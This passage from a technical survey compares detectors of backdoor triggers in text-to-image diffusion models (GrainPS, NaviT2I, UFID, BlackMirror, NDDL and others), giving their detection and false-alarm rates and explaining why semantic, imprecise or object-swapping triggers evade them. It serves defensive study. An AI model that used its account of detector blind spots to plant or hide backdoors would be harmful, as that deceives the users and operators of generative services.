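In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues explain that this works when the trigger takes over the whole picture. If the trigger "beautiful cat" only replaces the cat with a zebra, the other words in the prompt keep their normal maps. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *T2IShield* caught 95% of prompts with a Rickrolling trigger, which uses look-alike characters, but only 33% of those with an EvilEdit trigger, which swaps one object.

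Their own detector, GrainPS, compares word pairs instead. It pairs every word in the prompt with every object and checks whether the word changes the object's keys and values more than its meaning should:

score = similarity in the generator − similarity in a language model

For example, the generator might give "beautiful cat" and "cat" a similarity of 0.5 when the language model gives them 0.9. The score of −0.4 is below the threshold of −0.29, so "beautiful" is suspicious. "Motorcycle store" and "store" differ in the generator too, but they also differ in the language model, so the score stays higher. A prompt sets off an alarm only if one word's suspicious pairs add up to more than two, with a pair of neighbouring words counting as two.

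GrainPS detected between 86.9% and 94.5% of triggered prompts, depending on the attack. The reported results imply false alarm rates from 0.9% for Rickrolling to 17.3% for EvilEdit. The method might work on the word-pair backdoors that change who appears in the images, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it on those.

Dynamic Attention Analysis tracks how the maps change during denoising. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, focus on the marker that CLIP puts at the end of every prompt, whose embedding summarises the text. With a clean prompt, attention soon moves from this marker to the individual words, so the marker's map changes faster than the others. With a triggered prompt, it changes more slowly. The simpler version of the detector calculates

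A = Σⱼ (‖M_end,ⱼ₊₁ − M_end,ⱼ‖ − average of ‖Mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Mᵢ,ⱼ‖ over the other words)

where Mᵢ,ⱼ is the map of word i at step j, and the sum covers a few early steps. If the marker's map changes by 0.010 in one step and the others change by 0.007 on average, that step adds 0.003. If the marker's map changes by only 0.005, the step adds −0.002. A low total sets off an alarm.

The check takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for *T2IShield*, because it doesn't need a finished picture. A more elaborate version averaged an AUROC of 87.7% across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranging from 99.8% for Rickrolling to 61.3% for BadT2I. The researchers tuned both versions on other backdoors made with the same attacks, and a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have such examples.

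Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the attention deliberately. They multiply the scores S, which say how well each word matches each region, by a factor λ:

R(λ) = softmax(λS)V

Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1 for some region. Normally their shares of the influence are 73% and 27%. With λ = 0.2 the shares are 55% and 45%, and with λ = 10 the first word has practically all the influence. The detector records how much the layer's output changes for five values of λ and learns from 1,000 clean prompts which changes are normal.

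Li and colleagues prove that when λ is close to 1, the average change is roughly Γ(λ − 1)², so clean and triggered prompts can be distinguished if their values of Γ differ. They don't prove that the values do differ, and the detector uses factors from 0.2 to 20, most of them far from 1. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from experiments. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AUROC was at least 99.6% for Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, 92.9% for the sentence-structure attack IBA and 83.4% for EvilEdit.

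Accuracy for IBA was only 64.9%, so the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about 30 percentage points. The detector ranks IBA prompts well, but the threshold it learns from clean prompts is in the wrong place.

### Unusual early neuron activity

NaviT2I, presented by Zhai, Li and colleagues in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, removes one word at a time from the prompt and measures how much the denoiser's neuron activations change. It measures this only at the first denoising step, because early steps largely decide what the picture shows. When the researchers switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through, the final picture matched whichever prompt came first, even if that prompt was used for fewer steps.

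For each word k, apart from very common ones such as "the", NaviT2I calculates

V_k = (change in neuron activity without word k) / (change in the prompt's embedding without word k)

The division matters because removing an important word changes the activity even in a clean model. The prompt's score is the highest V divided by the average of roughly the lowest three quarters of the values. If six words have values of 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 and 5, the score is 5/0.975, or about 5.1. If the highest value is 1.2 instead of 5, the score is about 1.2.

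NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean prompts' scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, 11.5% of them will exceed this threshold. The many false alarms therefore result from the chosen threshold. Raising it to 2.33 standard deviations would cut false alarms to about 1%, but would also miss more triggers.

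NaviT2I's AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 96.3% over eight backdoors and was lowest for EvilEdit, at 85.5%. Checking a prompt took 1.2 seconds, a sixth of the time *T2IShield* needed on the same hardware. NaviT2I also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. On that model, AUROC was 99.9% for a Rickrolling trigger that replaced the picture and 82.8% for one that changed an attribute such as style.

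### Images that stay the same

UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It makes several altered versions of the prompt, for instance by adding random phrases, and generates a picture from each. It then uses CLIP to compare every pair of pictures (105 pairs for 15 pictures). High overall similarity suggests that a trigger is overriding the rest of the prompt.

UFID works well against VillanDiffusion, which produces nearly the same picture every time. It works much less well when the trigger only turns a cat into a dog, because the background still changes with the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that UFID caught every VillanDiffusion prompt but only 3.2% of EvilEdit prompts. It is also slow, taking 33 seconds per prompt in the NaviT2I tests and 47 seconds in tests by Wang and colleagues.

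### Images that contradict the prompt

*BlackMirror* also works without access to the generator's internals, but it compares the picture with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. If a user asks for a dog with an umbrella and gets a cat with an umbrella, the method treats "cat" as new, "dog" as missing and "umbrella" as safe.

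Clean generators also add and omit things, so this comparison alone had a false alarm rate of 93%. The method therefore removes some of the safe objects from the prompt, generates five more pictures and asks the vision-language model whether each suspicious object is there. A new object's score is its average probability of being present:

s = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

For a missing object, the method uses 1 − pᵢ instead. It raises an alarm only if the score is above 0.999, so the oddity has to appear in practically every picture.

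On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detection rate averaged 95.4% and the false alarm rate 15.1%. The study's text gives false alarm rates below 5% for attacks that swap objects, but its table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. Many of the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that some tests used only about 25 clean prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be 11% even if the measured rate is 0%.

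This approach has more difficulty detecting changes that don't contradict the prompt, such as drawing a female professor for "a professor". If the vision-language model listed "woman" as a new object, it would presumably also list "man" for a clean model that nearly always draws male professors.

### Departure from normal generation dynamics

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, published in September 2026, describes a detector called NDDL that learns how clean generation normally proceeds. At every denoising step, it summarises the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise in a vector r. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next vector, and the detector measures the error:

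E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

Here r̂ is the prediction and d is the length of the vector. The detector averages the errors over short windows of steps and uses the highest average, because a brief disturbance would disappear in an average over all 50 steps.

Against BadT2I, each of the three sources alone gave an accuracy between 58.7% and 63.5%, while all three together gave 99.0%. The middle steps were the most informative and the early steps the least, which was not the case for NaviT2I and the attention detectors. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy against Rickrolling was 91.2%.

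The table compares the main results for methods from 2025 and 2026. The rates for NaviT2I, UFID and BlackMirror come from the BlackMirror tests. The NDDL rates are limits calculated from its lowest accuracy, 96.8%, in tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Detector | Attacks tested | Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrainPS | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, personalization, EvilEdit | SD 1.4 | 87% to 95% | 1% to 17% |
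| NaviT2I | the same four and BadT2I | SD 1.5 | 62% to 94% | 4% to 18% |
| UFID | the same five | SD 1.5 | 65% to 100% | 0% to 68% |
| BlackMirror | the same five | SD 1.5 | 86% to 100% | 0% to 28% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, IBA, BadT2I | SD 1.4 | AUROC 61% to 99.8% | not given |
| Attention scaling | the same five as in the row above | SD 1.4 | AUROC 83% to 99.9% | not given |
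| NDDL | BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling, MasqLoRA, STEBA | SD 1.5 | at least 93.6% | at most 6.4% |

The "Personalization" attack makes a phrase such as "beautiful car" produce an image of a Chow Chow. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in a LoRA file, and STEBA is a faster way to plant one.

### How much depends on the attack

Chen and colleagues tested older detectors on their semantic backdoor, which responds to a scene described in any wording, and on six other attacks. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged. The top row shows the false alarm rate, which is the share of prompts flagged on a clean model.

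| Attack | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield (FTT) | T2IShield (CDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| Personalization | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| BadT2I | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| IBA | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Rickrolling | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| EvilEdit | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
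| Semantic backdoor | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

NaviT2I caught nearly every VillanDiffusion prompt, but it flagged the semantic backdoor's prompts barely more often than prompts given to a clean model. Testing it only on VillanDiffusion would make a defender far too confident in it.

These results come from the attackers, who had an interest in making their backdoor look hard to detect. EvilEdit was also difficult for NaviT2I to detect in other tests, but the detection rates vary. In BlackMirror's comparison, the rate was 62%, almost three times as high.

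Detection of the semantic backdoor also depends on its target. In the main test, the trigger produced several related things, such as an astronaut riding a horse. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, the FTT version of *T2IShield* flagged every triggered prompt and the CDA version flagged 98%, but NaviT2I still caught only 34%. *T2IShield*'s difficulty therefore came mostly from the target rather than the semantic trigger. FTT may also have raised many false alarms. Its accuracy was 80.4%, so if half the prompts were clean, it flagged 39% of those.

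No published study appears to have tested a later detector on this backdoor. The NDDL study tested no meaning-based trigger, and the closest trigger Li and colleagues tested was IBA's, which is a sentence structure. BlackMirror's tests covered only triggers made of words, phrases or characters, but its approach looks promising because an image of an astronaut on Mars plainly doesn't match a prompt for a cat chasing a butterfly. Its later prompts would also keep the whole trigger, because there would be no safe objects to remove.

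Results for the same detector and attack can also differ widely between studies. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CDA detector had an AUROC of 50.3% against BadT2I in tests by Wang and colleagues and 99.8% in tests by Li and colleagues. This may be because BadT2I has several versions, and one that swaps an object could leave quite different traces from one that stamps a patch on the picture.

For IBA, the corresponding figures were 81.5% and 5.5%. An AUROC of 5.5% means that the detector nearly always rated the triggered prompt as more normal than the clean one, so reversing its verdicts would have given 94.5%. IBA's training was meant to make attention look normal, and in this test it may have gone too far, making triggered prompts detectable because they looked more normal than clean ones.

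Wang and colleagues also tested *T2IShield* and Dynamic Attention Analysis on Hydra, their own attack. They report F1 scores from 8.2% to 66.2%, depending on the detector and the image collection. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the prompts were triggered, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7%.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Half the prompts in a typical test have a trigger, but very few would in ordinary use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger, and a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 9.8% of clean ones, as NaviT2I did for VillanDiffusion. Out of a million prompts, 100 would have a trigger, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 97,990 of the 999,900 clean prompts, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

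In general, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of triggered prompts, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would still leave only one correct alarm in about 100. For half the alarms to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes around 30,000 clean prompts without a single false alarm, while the tests described here used at most about 1,000 per attack.

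Some triggers would be much rarer than one in 10,000 prompts. "Doctor" and "reading" appeared together in three of about 7 million Midjourney prompts. At that rate, about one in 230,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A service could look for the trigger by counting alarms per word. If 100 prompts contain the trigger, about 99 of them set off an alarm, while 100 prompts containing an ordinary word would set off about ten. The trigger should stand out, and the operator could then generate test pictures with it. This wouldn't work if hardly anyone types the trigger, or if the trigger is a scene that users describe in different words each time.

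### How precision affects detection

Users can notice an imprecise backdoor more easily because it also spoils pictures generated from prompts that don't contain the full trigger. Zhai and colleagues measured false triggers for three versions of BadT2I. The version triggered by an invisible character never activated on clean prompts. The false trigger rate was 7.0% for the sentence "I like this photo" and 16.3% for a biblical writing style. The writing style also activated the backdoor only 28.5% of the time when it was present, so the researchers didn't count it as a successful attack.

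An imprecise trigger can be harder for an automatic detector to find. NaviT2I's AUROC was 97.0% when the trigger was the invisible character but 89.7% when it was the sentence. If part of the sentence is enough to activate the backdoor, removing one word may change little, so no word stands out. Zhai and colleagues argue that stealthy attacks usually need every part of the trigger, which makes each part easier to detect.

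The semantic backdoor is a counterexample, because NaviT2I rarely flagged it even though removing one part of the scene usually stops it. A likely reason is that NaviT2I's score compares the strongest word with the others. If "cat", "chased", "butterfly" and "yard" all matter about equally, none stands out.

UFID has the opposite weakness to NaviT2I. It relies on the target still appearing after the prompt is changed, but those changes can break a precise trigger. That is probably why training IBA with counterexamples made the attack much harder for this kind of detector to catch.

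A detector that looks only for triggers will miss damage to prompts that don't contain one. A filter that blocked every triggered prompt would still let through a request for a black-and-white photo that the backdoored model draws in colour. Nightshade has no separate trigger to find.

The usual tests label every prompt without a trigger as clean, so a detector that flagged such damage, as in the colour photo, would be marked down for a false alarm. NaviT2I, NDDL and the scaling method also learn what is normal by running clean prompts through the suspect model. If the attack has changed how the model handles those prompts, these methods will treat its side effects as normal. BlackMirror is better placed to detect the damage because it compares the picture with the request.

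### Altering the prompt

A service can also alter every prompt slightly to try to break any trigger, without first deciding which prompts are suspicious. In 2024, Chew and colleagues tested small changes to wording and spelling on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The changes stopped most triggers, but those planted with VillanDiffusion still worked some of the time.

Image quality, as measured by FID, improved for all six backdoors, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 for Rickrolling (lower is better). But the researchers calculated FID using 3,000 descriptions of faces, so a model could draw realistic faces with the wrong hair colour and still score well.

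The IBA tests give clearer evidence of side effects. A heavy version of the same defence badly damaged the pictures from ordinary prompts and still let about a third of the triggered prompts through. According to Zhai and colleagues, deleting unusual words, a common defence for models that classify text, also makes generated pictures worse. Users often include an unusual word because they want something unusual in the picture.

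Replacing look-alike characters with Latin letters should have almost no downside for English prompts, and it removes that type of trigger entirely. It would garble prompts in Russian or Greek, so a service would have to apply it only to stray characters in otherwise Latin text.

A service could limit the side effects of altering prompts by altering only those that a detector flags. At a false alarm rate of 9.8%, about nine out of ten clean prompts would stay as the user wrote them. After a false alarm, the user would get a slightly different picture instead of a refusal.

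Rewording won't stop a backdoor that responds to meaning, as the semantic backdoor does. It can also introduce a problem that the original prompt didn't have. If a service replaced "lecturer" with "professor" on a model with the professor backdoor, the new word would change who appears in the picture even without the rest of the trigger.
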